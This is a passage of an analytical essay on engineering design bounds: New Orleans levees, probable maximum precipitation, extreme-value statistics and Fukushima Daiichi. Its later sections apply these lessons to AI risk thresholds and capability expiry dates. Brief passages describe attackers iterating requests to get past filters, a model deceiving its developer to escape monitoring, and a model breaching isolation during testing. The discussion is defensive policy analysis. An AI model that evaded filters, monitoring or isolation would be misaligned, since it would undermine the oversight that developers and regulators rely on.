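We can calculate the chance that a high-water record will be broken without knowing anything about storms. If conditions stay the same, the highest water in n + m years is equally likely to come in any of those years. The chance that the next m years will break the record set over the past n is therefore m/(n + m). With 190 years of records and a substation that will operate for another 50 years, that is 50/240, or about 21 percent. With only 50 years of records, it is 50 percent.

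A margin lowers these odds, but nobody can tell by how much from the record alone, because it contains no events of that size. An extra 1.5 feet might make an exceedance ten times less likely on one coast and hardly less likely on another.

### The hurricane behind the New Orleans levees

Congress told the US Army Corps of Engineers to protect New Orleans against the most severe weather "reasonably characteristic" of the region. Andersen, Battjes and colleagues (2007), in *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System*, trace how the Corps turned this phrase into numbers. They served on an American Society of Civil Engineers panel that reviewed the official inquiry into Hurricane Katrina.

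In 1959 the Weather Bureau recommended pressures, storm sizes and wind speeds for the Standard Project Hurricane, based on its study of the hurricanes of 1900 to 1956. Its wind speeds for New Orleans were 101 to 111 miles per hour. The Corps designed the Lake Pontchartrain levees, whose failure later caused most of the flooding, for 100 miles per hour. The bureau had also defined a worse storm, the probable maximum hurricane, with winds that a 1979 revision put at 151 to 160 miles per hour. The Corps did not check the levees against that storm. It also appears to have ignored the 1979 update of the Standard Project Hurricane, even for a project it designed afterwards.

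Andersen and colleagues compare these figures with Katrina's peak wind of 161 miles per hour. The comparison is slightly unfair to the designers, because Katrina reached that speed over the open Gulf of Mexico and had weakened to about 127 miles per hour when its eye came ashore. But 127 is still well above 100, and Katrina's earlier strength had already added to the surge.

A more basic problem was that "reasonably characteristic" is not a probability. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *New Orleans Levee Systems* (2006) points out that nobody ever defined the Standard Project Hurricane as a 100-year or 300-year storm. As a result, nobody could say how much risk the city was accepting. Even after the disaster, Andersen and colleagues could only place Katrina between a 50-year and a 500-year storm. In the 40 years after Hurricane Betsy, which struck in 1965 and prompted most of the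 building, the chance of a storm at least as bad as Katrina was about 55 percent if Katrina was a 50-year storm and about 8 percent if it was a 500-year storm.

The New Orleans system failed once in 40 years, and about 1,000 people died. The panel compared this with the US government's guidelines for major dams, under which a dam that threatened as many lives would need a yearly chance of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The panel accepts that society may tolerate different risks from levees and dams, but a gap this large is hard to explain as a deliberate choice.

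The walls were also lower than designed, so they protected against a smaller surge than intended. Builders had measured heights from the wrong reference level, and the ground was sinking by about 0.2 inches a year on average. Together, these problems left some levees and walls along the Industrial Canal as much as 3 feet too low. The peak surge was generally 1 to 3 feet above the tops, so walls at the intended height would have prevented some of the overtopping.

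### Floodwalls that failed below their design load

Overtopping caused most of the roughly 50 breaches, but in some places the foundation failed while the water was still below the design level. On the 17th Street Canal, one of those places, a 450-foot section of wall gave way when the water was about 5 feet below the top of the wall.

Engineers measure the margin against this kind of failure with a factor of safety, which is the soil's resistance to sliding divided by the force pushing the levee outward. The levee slides if the factor falls below 1. The designers aimed for 1.3, while the Corps' current guidance sets a minimum of 1.4 to 1.5 under long-term conditions. The designers assumed a soil strength of 0.19 tons per square foot, but borings near the breach indicate about 0.13. They had pooled samples from a mile and a half of levee and had drilled along its centre line, where the levee's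 weight had compressed and strengthened the clay.

Andersen and colleagues calculate that the water-filled gap behind the leaning wall lowered the factor of safety by about 30 percent, which alone was enough to reduce it from 1.3 to roughly 1. At the northern breach on the London Avenue Canal, the gap reduced the factor from about 2.0 to 1.0. Choosing a different design hurricane could not have made up for leaving the gap out of the calculations.

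### A supposed physical maximum

US engineers have tried to avoid the question of probability when designing dams and nuclear plants. They design for the flood that would follow the probable maximum precipitation, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) defines as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area, in a given time, at a given place and season. If such a maximum exists and engineers know it, it is the ideal bound, because no storm can exceed it. This approach applies to more than 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear plants.

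The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) finds no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit. Storms have exceeded some of the published maxima.

To estimate the maximum rainfall at a site, an analyst starts with a catalogue of extreme storms and decides which of them could have happened there. The analyst then scales up each storm's rainfall in proportion to the moisture in the wettest air the storm could have drawn on. For example, if a storm dropped 500 millimetres from air containing 50 millimetres of water, and the air at the site can contain 65, the estimate becomes 500 × 65/50 = 650 millimetres. In mountains, a further factor adjusts for the terrain. The analyst takes the largest result as the "maximum".

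In practice, the supposed physical maximum is the worst event recorded across a wider region, plus a margin. Some of those records are weak evidence. In July 1942, a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours, measured with a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far analysts think that storm could have moved. The moisture adjustment assumes that rain increases in proportion to the water in the air. The National Academies committee calls the adjustment a plausible safety factor without a solid scientific foundation, because neither models nor observations support that assumption.

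The label also covers very different levels of risk. Rough assessments put the yearly chance of exceeding today's estimates at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 at every high-hazard dam, the committee expects about two dams a year would fail catastrophically, which it thinks society would probably not accept.

The method still has a good record. Dams have very rarely failed because a flood exceeded their design criteria, and when the National Academies reviewed the method in 1994, they kept it partly for lack of a clearly better alternative. The record is useful evidence because it covers 16,000 dams. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance of exceedance per year, we would expect one exceedance among them in about 600 years, compared with more than one a year if the chance were 1 in 10,000. So few failures suggest that the typical risk is nearer the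 low end, although a dam can survive some exceedances. But the record doesn't show which dams are dangerous, and the climate it comes from is changing. NOAA's national programme of estimates ended in 1999, and some regions have gone more than 60 years without an update.

The committee recommends redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any given year during a specified climate period. Government agencies would have to set that probability. *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions* (Holman, Verdin and Keeney, 2026) reports that many engineering projects still use the old approach.

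### A chosen yearly probability

The designers on Scilly chose a bound with a return period of 200 years. When the return period is T years, a site has a 1 − 1/T chance of getting through any one year without a disturbance that exceeds the bound. If the years are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. For a 100-year bound and a 30-year mortgage, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent. The term "100-year" encourages people to expect a century of safety, which is one reason to state the probability over the life of the structure instead.

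The number of sites matters as much as the number of years. Suppose a country has 400 independent sites, each with a 10,000-year bound. Over 40 years they accumulate 16,000 site-years, so the expected number of exceedances is 16,000/10,000 = 1.6, and the chance of at least one is about 80 percent. A regulator who accepts a 1-in-10,000 annual risk at each site is therefore accepting that at least one site will probably exceed its bound in that time. If the sites are not independent, the expected number is still 1.6, but the exceedances tend to happen together, as many equipment failures did in the Texas winter storm of 2021.

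Observation alone can't confirm that a bound will be exceeded only rarely. Suppose a site has gone 100 years without an exceedance. If the true yearly rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls below 5 percent once p is greater than about 0.03, so an analyst can rule out only yearly rates above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The bound could still be exceeded once every 34 years on average. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 per year in the same way would take about 30,000 years without an exceedance.

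After Sandy, Con Edison adopted a standard based on probability. It now retrofits stations to withstand the 100-year flood level on the latest federal flood maps, plus three feet. The company reached this figure in talks with its regulator, city officials, the state attorney general's office and environmental groups. Consulting them was sensible because choosing an acceptable risk is not a purely technical decision.

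### Extrapolating beyond the record

To find the level that goes with a rare probability, analysts fit a curve to the highest value observed in each year. The usual choice is the generalized extreme value distribution. Under fairly broad conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows this distribution, much as an average of many values approximately follows a bell curve. It has three parameters: the location μ, which sets the typical yearly maximum, the scale σ, which sets how much the maxima vary, and the shape ξ, which determines how quickly very large events become rarer. With y = −ln(1 − 1/T), the level for a return period of T years is

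z(T) = μ + (σ/ξ) × (y^(−ξ) − 1)  if ξ is not 0

z(T) = μ − σ × ln(y)  if ξ = 0

An imaginary coast has a location parameter of 3 metres and a scale parameter of 0.5 metres. The table gives the water level, in metres, for three possible values of the shape parameter.

| Return period | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 100 years | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
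| 1,000 years | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 years | 5.1 | 7.6 | 16.3 |

A person living on this coast would barely notice the difference between the shapes in an ordinary decade. At the 1,000-year return period, a shape of 0.2 adds 4 metres to the height of the wall. A negative shape implies that the water can never rise above a ceiling, here 5.5 metres. The old definition of probable maximum precipitation amounts to assuming such a ceiling for rain, and the National Academies committee concludes that the evidence does not support that assumption.

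A short record contains too few large events to determine the shape precisely. Fifty years of data include about five maxima above the 10-year level and, more often than not, none above the 100-year level. The usual estimates of the shape from 50 maxima have a standard error of about 0.1, so an estimate of 0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, the full range in the table. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so narrowing the range to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 800 years of data.

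Suppose the designers assume a shape of 0 and build a 6.5-metre wall to protect against the 1,000-year flood. If the true shape is 0.2, water will go over the wall about once in 77 years. A 50-year record would still have a roughly even chance of containing no flood that high, so the designers might have no warning of their mistake.

The shape also determines how much protection a fixed margin adds. On the same coast, the 100-year level plus three feet has a return period of about 620 years at shape 0 but only about 200 years at shape 0.2. A margin in feet is easy to explain and build, but it does not add a known amount of safety.

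For dams, the records are even shorter relative to the events that matter. Rainfall records cover 10 to 100 years, while the relevant return periods run from 10,000 to 10 million years. NOAA's published estimates stop at the 1,000-year storm, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes is often not rare enough for high-hazard dams or nuclear facilities. The National Academies committee wants to run detailed climate models many times with slightly different starting conditions, until there are enough simulated storms to estimate the extremes directly. It thinks this will be possible within a decade, but warns that finer detail does not guarantee a suitable model, because simulated storms are sensitive to how the model approximates clouds and turbulence. Thousands of simulated years can establish how extreme rainfall is distributed in the model, but applying that distribution to the real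 atmosphere still requires assuming that the world model is accurate.

### When the odds change from year to year

The return-period formula assumes the same odds every year. If the sea rises by 0.3 metres on the imaginary coast with shape 0, the old 100-year level becomes roughly a 55-year level. With odds that change, the chance of at least one exceedance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the chance in year i. If the yearly chance climbs steadily from 1 in 100 to 1 in 55 over 50 years, the chance of an exceedance in that time is about 51 percent, compared with 40 percent if nothing changes.

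A changing climate also makes old observations less useful, because estimates that include them partly describe a climate that no longer exists. But dropping them leaves analysts even fewer years from which to estimate the shape. Weighted conformal prediction involves the same trade-off. The National Academies committee addresses this by attaching every estimate to a specified climate period, present or future, so that users know when it stops applying.

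### Disturbances that somebody chooses

Regulators in older industries often express risk limits as frequencies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that, under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

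A return period or failure rate is meaningful only if disturbances arrive more or less at random. Consider a filter that misses 1 harmful request in 100,000. If we apply the return-period formula to attempts instead of years, an attacker who sends 100,000 random variations has a 63 percent chance of getting one through. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Unlike a storm surge that gets past a sea wall, a successful attack also makes later ones more likely to succeed, because the attacker can send the same request again and tell other people about it. The failure rate for the requests that matter can therefore quickly rise from 1 in 100,000 to close to 100 percent.

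For deliberate attacks, a designer needs to consider how hard an attack would be to carry out instead of how often it would occur. One option is to prove a guarantee for every disturbance within a bound, as in neural network verification. But an attacker can choose an input outside the bound, so the bound should restrict something that attackers do not control. The list of machines that an AI system can reach is a better candidate than the wording of the requests it receives.

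Another option is to specify how many attempts, how much time and money, and what access to the model the attacker has. If skilled testers report that they found no way through in 500 hours, others can check the claim and repeat the test. Such a claim is weaker than a proof and goes out of date as attackers get better tools, but it is more informative than a failure rate measured on random requests. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats threat modelling, in which somebody intends the harm, as a distinct kind of risk modelling.

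AI systems can also discover and exploit ways of failing that their designers did not anticipate. Engineers usually calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its parts and the connections between them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method does not work for modern AI, both because of these unanticipated failures and because AI has no comparable parts. Developers also keep changing it through further training and new releases. The paper still recommends numerical estimates, but in coarse bands such as factors of ten, with the evidence and assumptions behind each one written down.

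Coarse bands are useful for deciding which risks to address first, but they cannot support a figure like one in a billion. A century of work on extreme rainfall has left estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, and AI developers have far less data on a system that changes much faster. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable and use this to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. They recommend that companies then rely mainly on these thresholds, because abilities are easier to measure than risks.

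Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They recommend the same for AI but acknowledge that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees about their behaviour. For now, firm guarantees probably have to come from the controls around a model, such as limits on its permissions and network connections.

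An AI system can also change its own surroundings, as in the example of drivers and automated vehicles, so data from before a release may not describe conditions after it. The closest equivalent of the National Academies' "specified climate period" would be a bound that specifies the model version, its permissions, its users and an end date.

### The cost of a bound that is too wide

A designer who assumes the worst because of this uncertainty will build a higher sea wall, which mainly costs more money. Above some height, that money would save more lives elsewhere, because each addition to the wall reduces the risk by less. On the imaginary coast with shape 0, every extra 1.15 metres or so makes an exceedance ten times rarer. Raising the wall from a 100-year to a 1,000-year bound cuts the yearly chance of exceedance by 0.9 percentage points, but the next 1.15 metres cuts it by only 0.09.

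For an AI guarantee, the cost is usually in what the system may do. Suppose an automated vehicle must always be able to stop within the 100 metres that its sensors can see. At speed v, with a reaction time of half a second and a braking deceleration a, this requires

0.5v + v²/(2a) ≤ 100 metres

On a dry road, where a might be 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle can travel at up to about 123 kilometres per hour. If the bound includes ice, with a at 1, the limit falls to 49 kilometres per hour everywhere, even on dry roads. If the bound also includes obstacles that appear without warning directly in front of the vehicle, the only speed that satisfies the guarantee is zero, and the vehicle is useless even though the proof is correct.

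This gives developers a motive to choose a narrow bound. Koessler and colleagues similarly warn that developers may be tempted to produce artificially low risk estimates to fit under a threshold, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds. The Corps chose 100 miles per hour, just below the range it had been given, which shows why it helps if the people who pay for a wide bound are not the only ones who choose the bound.

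Designers can often avoid using a single bound for all conditions. If the vehicle can reliably detect ice before it has to brake, one bound can cover dry roads and a stricter speed limit can apply on ice. Otherwise, the bound that applies all the time should include ice, even if the vehicle then has to drive more slowly on dry roads. How wide a bound has to be therefore depends partly on whether the system can recognise a change in conditions in time to respond.

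## Revising a bound when the evidence changes: Fukushima Daiichi

After designers choose a bound, new evidence may suggest that a larger disturbance is possible. Someone then has to decide whether to change the bound and what to do while experts disagree. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, faced this decision in 2008, when its own calculation showed that a tsunami could flood the plant. TEPCO chose to study the question further and added no protection in the meantime. A tsunami of about the calculated height struck in March 2011.

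### The original bound

TEPCO based its first tsunami bound on a single event, the 1960 earthquake in Chile, whose tsunami reached 3.122 metres at Onahama Port, 50 kilometres south of the site. That figure went into the licence in 1966. It was still the licensed design basis in 2011, according to the technical volume on safety assessment in the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015).

The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 metres high. TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for the buildings of reactor Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for those of Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps at 4 metres. Lowering the site made it cheaper to pump up cooling water from the sea and exposed firmer rock for the foundations. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 were almost 7 metres above the bound of 3.122 metres, and the pumps were less than 1 metre above it.

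Engineers in other countries also relied on historical records in the 1960s, but they usually compensated for short records by assuming an earthquake larger than any on record and placing it at the point closest to the site. TEPCO did neither, and it treated the absence of large earthquakes off Fukushima in a few hundred years of records as a reason not to plan for one. This was a weak reason, because if such an earthquake happened once in 1,000 years on average, 400 years of records would still contain none about two times in three.

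### Higher estimates

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. TEPCO ran 145 simulations with it and estimated a height of 5.7 metres. New data on the seabed and tides increased the estimate to 6.1 metres in 2009. In response to both figures, TEPCO raised the motors of the pumps that remove heat from the reactors after a shutdown.

The method included a list, drawn mainly from past events, of places where an earthquake could start a tsunami. The list omitted the part of the Japan Trench opposite Fukushima, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. TEPCO's simulations varied the depth, angle and position of the listed sources, so more runs could not have revealed the danger from a source missing from the list.

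Also in 2002, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, proposed instead that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO describes its trial calculation as part of an internal investigation into how to handle this proposal. The Headquarters had not specified how the seabed would move, so in 2008 TEPCO took a model of an 1896 earthquake that had struck more than 100 kilometres to the north and placed it off Fukushima.

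The calculated water level was 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the reactors and 13.7 metres at the north end of the site. At the south end it was 15.7 metres, nearly 6 metres above the ground under Units 1 to 4.

TEPCO also tried a model of the Jogan earthquake of 869, which researchers had reconstructed from sand and mud that its tsunami left inland. This model gave water heights of 8.7 to 9.2 metres, too low to reach the main buildings. The other trial predicted that those buildings would flood, but both put the water more than 2 metres above the level for which TEPCO had protected the pumps.

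### The decision to keep studying

TEPCO gave five reasons for not acting on the trials:

- No record existed of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
- The civil engineers' method was the agreed national standard, and other utilities used it.
- Neither the government's disaster council nor the local prefectures assumed a tsunami source there.
- Japanese scientists did not think an earthquake above magnitude 9 was credible in the trench.
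- The Jogan tsunami needed more research before anybody used it to assess a nuclear site.

In 2009 the utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the tsunami sources in its method. TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami protection in August 2010. Both efforts were still in progress when the tsunami came.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew about the higher estimates from the standard method. It had not asked for them, TEPCO did not formally submit them, and NISA neither approved nor rejected them. The IAEA notes that the estimate had almost doubled in 2002 without NISA taking notice. Regarding the trial calculations, NISA agreed that more study was needed but did not require TEPCO to act promptly. In 2006 NISA had told utilities to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but the tsunami part of that work was not due until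 2016. According to Japanese accounts from before the accident, the regulator also had no authority to change a plant's design basis.

Because the revisions were voluntary, none of them was added to the plant's permit. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* mistakenly lists the permit level as 5.7 metres, when it was 3.122 metres.

### How the flood removed power and instruments

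The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, as designed. Radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat after shutdown, and pumps or other cooling systems have to remove it. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the sea walls stopped it. The second came about 10 minutes later and reached 14 to 15 metres. The earthquake had also lowered the ground by about 0.66 metres.

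The plant then lost its power in stages:

1. The earthquake had already cut all the power lines from outside. Six of the seven lines ran to the same substation, and several shared pylons. Twelve emergency diesel generators started, as intended.
2. The wave wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore. Nine of the twelve generators needed seawater for cooling.
3. Water ran into the basements, which housed most of the generators. Two air-cooled generators stood on a ground floor and stayed dry, but the switchgear that distributed their power was in the basement below. Only one generator, at Unit 6, continued to supply power. Units 1 to 5 had lost all alternating current (AC), the type of electricity that runs large pumps.
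4. The batteries, or the panels connected to them, flooded in Units 1, 2 and 4. Within 10 to 15 minutes those units had also lost direct current (DC), which runs instruments and controls.
5. Without DC power, the operators of Units 1 and 2 could not read the pressure or water level in the reactors, or tell which valves were open.

Losing instruments did as much as losing pumps to make the accident unmanageable. Just before the tsunami, the operators of Unit 1 had switched off its emergency condenser, which cools the reactor without pumps, because their procedures limited how fast the temperature could fall. They then lost the indicators that showed its status. When some lights came back about two and a half hours later, they tried to restart it and failed. The fuel was probably damaged within four to five hours of the tsunami.

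At Unit 2, by contrast, the cooling system was working, but nobody could tell. The operators assumed it had failed and predicted that the fuel would be exposed that evening, and the government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave. Early the next morning, a team confirmed that the system was running. It ran for about 68 hours in all.

The operators' backup plan was to pump water into the reactors with fire engines. In Unit 1, the pumps could do this only if the reactor pressure was below about 8 bar, but it was near 70 bar. To lower it, the operators needed to open relief valves, which required DC power and compressed gas.

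The plant's written procedures covered a loss of all AC power, and the batteries could last eight hours in that state. No procedure covered a loss of AC and DC power together. According to the Director General's report, the summary volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the accident guidelines assumed that AC power would return promptly and that DC power and compressed air would always be available. The guidelines also did not cover an accident at several reactors at once. TEPCO's approach was in line with typical international practice.

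TEPCO's risk analyses had left out flooding as a common cause of failure, although a small flood had already occurred at the plant. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it entered the room housing the reactor's emergency power system.

The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3. Hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

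### Three other plants hit by the same tsunami

The tsunami reached three other plants where reactors had been running, and all of them shut down safely. The table gives heights in metres above local reference levels, which differ slightly between plants. Most of the heights come from the IAEA's technical volume, and the ground level at Tokai Daini comes from the American Nuclear Society.

| Plant | Ground at main buildings | Estimate made in 2002 | Tsunami in 2011 | Power that survived | Outcome |
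|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 10 (Units 1–4), 13 (Units 5–6) | 5.7 | 13.1, with flooding up to 15.5 | One diesel generator, at Unit 6 | Fuel melted in three reactors |
| Fukushima Daini | 12 | 5.2 | 9.1, with flooding up to 14.5 | One outside line | All four reactors cold within about four days |
| Onagawa | 14.8 | 13.6 | 13.8 | Outside power, reported for Unit 2 | Safe shutdown |
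| Tokai Daini | 6.1 to 8.0 | 4.9 | 5.4 | Two of three diesel generators | Safe shutdown |

People most often contrast Fukushima Daiichi with Onagawa, a plant 120 kilometres to the north where, UN News (2012) reports, the shaking was among the strongest at any plant. Onagawa escaped the tsunami because of its elevation, not because of a better first estimate. In 1970 its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, searched the literature and put the highest tsunami at only 2 to 3 metres. The company raised this to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, but the plant stood at 14.8 metres, above even the highest estimate. The wave stopped about a metre short of the plant. The American Nuclear Society gives lower figures for both the ground and the wave, but the gap is almost the same.

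Even so, water entered the Onagawa plant and disabled a cooling system at Unit 2, according to the Laka Foundation's *Failure of the reactor component cooling water system and others by tsunami*. The unit had been starting up for less than an hour when the earthquake struck and was still below 100 degrees Celsius, so it needed little cooling.

In 2007 the local prefecture published a new tsunami scenario, which raised the estimate for the Tokai Daini plant to 5.7 metres. The owner decided to build a 7-metre wall around the seawater pumps. The IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) found that one of the two pump bays was already watertight when the tsunami arrived, but the other was unfinished. The unfinished bay flooded, and the plant lost one of its three generators. The wave was higher than the 2002 estimate but lower than the 2007 one, so the prompt revision is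 probably why the other two generators kept running.

Fukushima Daini, which TEPCO also owns, was less well prepared than its outcome suggests. The flood disabled the core cooling functions of three of its four reactors. But one outside power line survived, and the operators could still read their instruments, lower the pressure and pump in water. Workers laid more than 9 kilometres of temporary cable in 16 hours and replaced flooded motors. If that last power line had failed too, the outcome at Daini might have been similar to Daiichi's. Early reports put the wave at Daini at 6.5 to 7 metres, well below the IAEA's later figure of 9.1 metres.

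### The case for waiting, and the reply

TEPCO's decision was easier to defend in 2008 than it looks now. The trial calculation used an earthquake from a different part of the trench. The Jogan model gave a much lower flood, and TEPCO found traces of that tsunami in two of the five boreholes it dug near its two Fukushima plants. An experimental study in 2006 had put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, although TEPCO did not treat that as a real forecast. A large sea wall takes years to build, and one built to the wrong height or in the wrong place wastes money that could have reduced other risks.

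The trial calculation also matched the tsunami's height partly by luck. It assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and the 2011 earthquake was far larger. According to the IAEA, the earthquake produced several trains of waves, and some reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another. Nobody had anticipated this. A fair judgement of the decision should therefore rest on what TEPCO knew at the time and give little weight to the match in height.

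These arguments support more research before building a wall, but they do not justify doing nothing in the meantime. Suppose TEPCO had given the Headquarters only a 10 percent chance of being right, and that, if it was right, such a tsunami would come once in 500 years. The chance of a flood during a three-year study would then be

0.1 × 3/500 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percent

If the flood would do $100 billion of damage, preventing it would be worth up to $60 million for those three years alone. That would pay for many watertight doors, spare batteries and portable pumps, and for written instructions on what to do when all power fails, though perhaps not for a large sea wall.

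It is uncertain whether such measures would have prevented the accident. Unit 3's batteries were on a slightly higher floor and survived, so the operators could monitor the reactor and keep it cool for about a day and a half. Its fuel began to melt about 43 hours after the tsunami, compared with four or five hours in Unit 1. Dry batteries would therefore have delayed the meltdowns but not prevented them, unless TEPCO had also provided a way to recharge the batteries or inject water at low pressure.

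A better objection is that companies will stop running trial calculations if every alarming result obliges them to spend money. A regulator can reduce this problem by tying the duty to evidence that a company does not control. The opinion that the Headquarters published in 2002, six years before TEPCO's calculation, could have triggered the duty.

### A procedure for revising a bound

The IAEA recommends regular reassessment, attention to dissenting experts, and interim measures while people wait for confirmation. To turn this advice into a procedure, the people responsible for a bound need to answer four questions before new evidence arrives.

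| Question | A workable rule | What happened at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence reopens the bound? | An exceedance here or at a similar system, an estimate above the bound from a qualified body, a new method or data set, or the bound's expiry date | A government body's opinion in 2002 did not reopen it |
| Who must act? | The operator reports the evidence to a regulator, which can order changes | TEPCO acted voluntarily, and NISA required nothing |
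| By what date? | A fixed deadline for the study, after which the higher estimate becomes the bound unless someone has refuted it | The review of tsunami sources was still open after about two years |
| What protects people meanwhile? | Protection of the most critical functions against the higher estimate, or restricted operation | None beyond the measures for 6.1 metres |

The rule about the deadline matters most. At Fukushima, the old bound stayed in force while experts disagreed, so TEPCO faced no consequences for delaying until the tsunami came. If the higher estimate takes effect by default, the operator has a reason to finish the research.

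This rule could be abused, since anyone can produce an alarming estimate. The list of qualified bodies should therefore be fixed in advance and include some that are independent of the operator. The rule should not require a consensus among experts. Japanese scientists broadly agreed that a magnitude 9 earthquake was not credible off Fukushima, although Chile and Alaska, on the same ring of Pacific faults, had each had an earthquake above magnitude 9 in the 1960s.

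The deadline also has to match how fast the risk can change. The chance of a large tsunami off Fukushima was much the same in 2008 and 2011, so a three-year delay exposed the plant to about three years of a small annual risk. A delay is more dangerous if the disturbance is growing.

### Expiry dates for AI capability bounds

Many AI safety arguments assume that a model cannot do some dangerous task. Developers usually support this bound on capability with tests that show a margin between what the model can do and what the task requires. The margin shrinks as models improve.

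The evaluation group METR measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, a margin lasts for

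3.6 months × log₂(bound / current level)

For example, suppose a developer argues that its models cannot carry out a certain cyberattack because the attack would take a skilled person 100 hours, and its best model has a time horizon of 25 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, this fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months, and a tenfold margin would last about a year. In the three years or so between TEPCO's trial calculation and the tsunami, a quantity growing at that rate would double ten times, increasing about a thousandfold.

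An expiry date of 7.2 months is probably too late. A model whose time horizon equals the length of the attack would succeed in about half its attempts, and an attacker may need only one success, so some of the danger arrives before the margin reaches zero. The doubling time is also uncertain. The same margin would last 6 months if the doubling time were 3 months, and 10 months if it were 5. A cautious developer would assume the shorter doubling time.

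The developer also needs time to respond. If stronger safeguards take four months to build, work on them has to begin about three months after the test, even though the bound will still hold comfortably then. At Tokai Daini, work on the pump bays started slightly late and was only half finished when the tsunami arrived.

METR's trend describes successive models, and a single unchanged model will not double its abilities every few months. An expiry date is still useful for a released model, because users can give it better tools or train it further. The date matters more for a claim about everything a company builds, since the next model may be ready before anyone has reviewed the old argument. Developers would need to measure separate trends for abilities other than software, such as biology or persuasion. Where they have no trend, a short fixed period is safer than no expiry date.

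When the date passes, the bound and any permission that depended on it should lapse unless new tests renew the bound. The developer then has to show that the model is still below the bound, so a regulator does not have to prove that the model has crossed it.

### What incident-reporting laws would bring to light

Two US state laws will give officials some of the evidence that could justify revising a bound. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

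These duties should reveal serious cases where events exceed a bound. For example, SB 53 counts it as an incident when a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured as a result. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials who receive such a report from one company could ask whether other companies rely on the same assumption.

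Near misses are less certain to be reported. If a model gets past its isolation during a test without hurting or deceiving anyone, the developer may reasonably conclude that the law does not require a report. That is unfortunate, because such a breach shows that an isolation assumption is false before anyone is hurt.

A law of this type doesn't cover forecasts either, so TEPCO would not have had to report its trial calculation, and its first report would have described the flood. The AI equivalent is an internal estimate that the next model will pass a capability bound, or a disputed test result suggesting that the current one already has. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and by protecting employees who report serious dangers. But a summary can omit a minority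 view, and a whistleblower has to know about the estimate and be willing to come forward.

Neither law requires anyone to reconsider a bound or add interim protection in response to a report. NISA already knew that TEPCO's estimates had risen, so legislators who want reports to change what developers do also need to specify who must respond and by when.

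## Finding combined and unlisted disturbances: three grid failures

The tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi was a kind of disturbance already on the plant's list, but experts disagreed about how large it could be. A procedure for revising bounds helps less when several disturbances happen together or when one is not on the list. Electricity grids provide good evidence on both problems. Their operators plan for the loss of one major component at a time, and three large failures since 2019 fell outside that rule in different ways.

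### The N-1 rule

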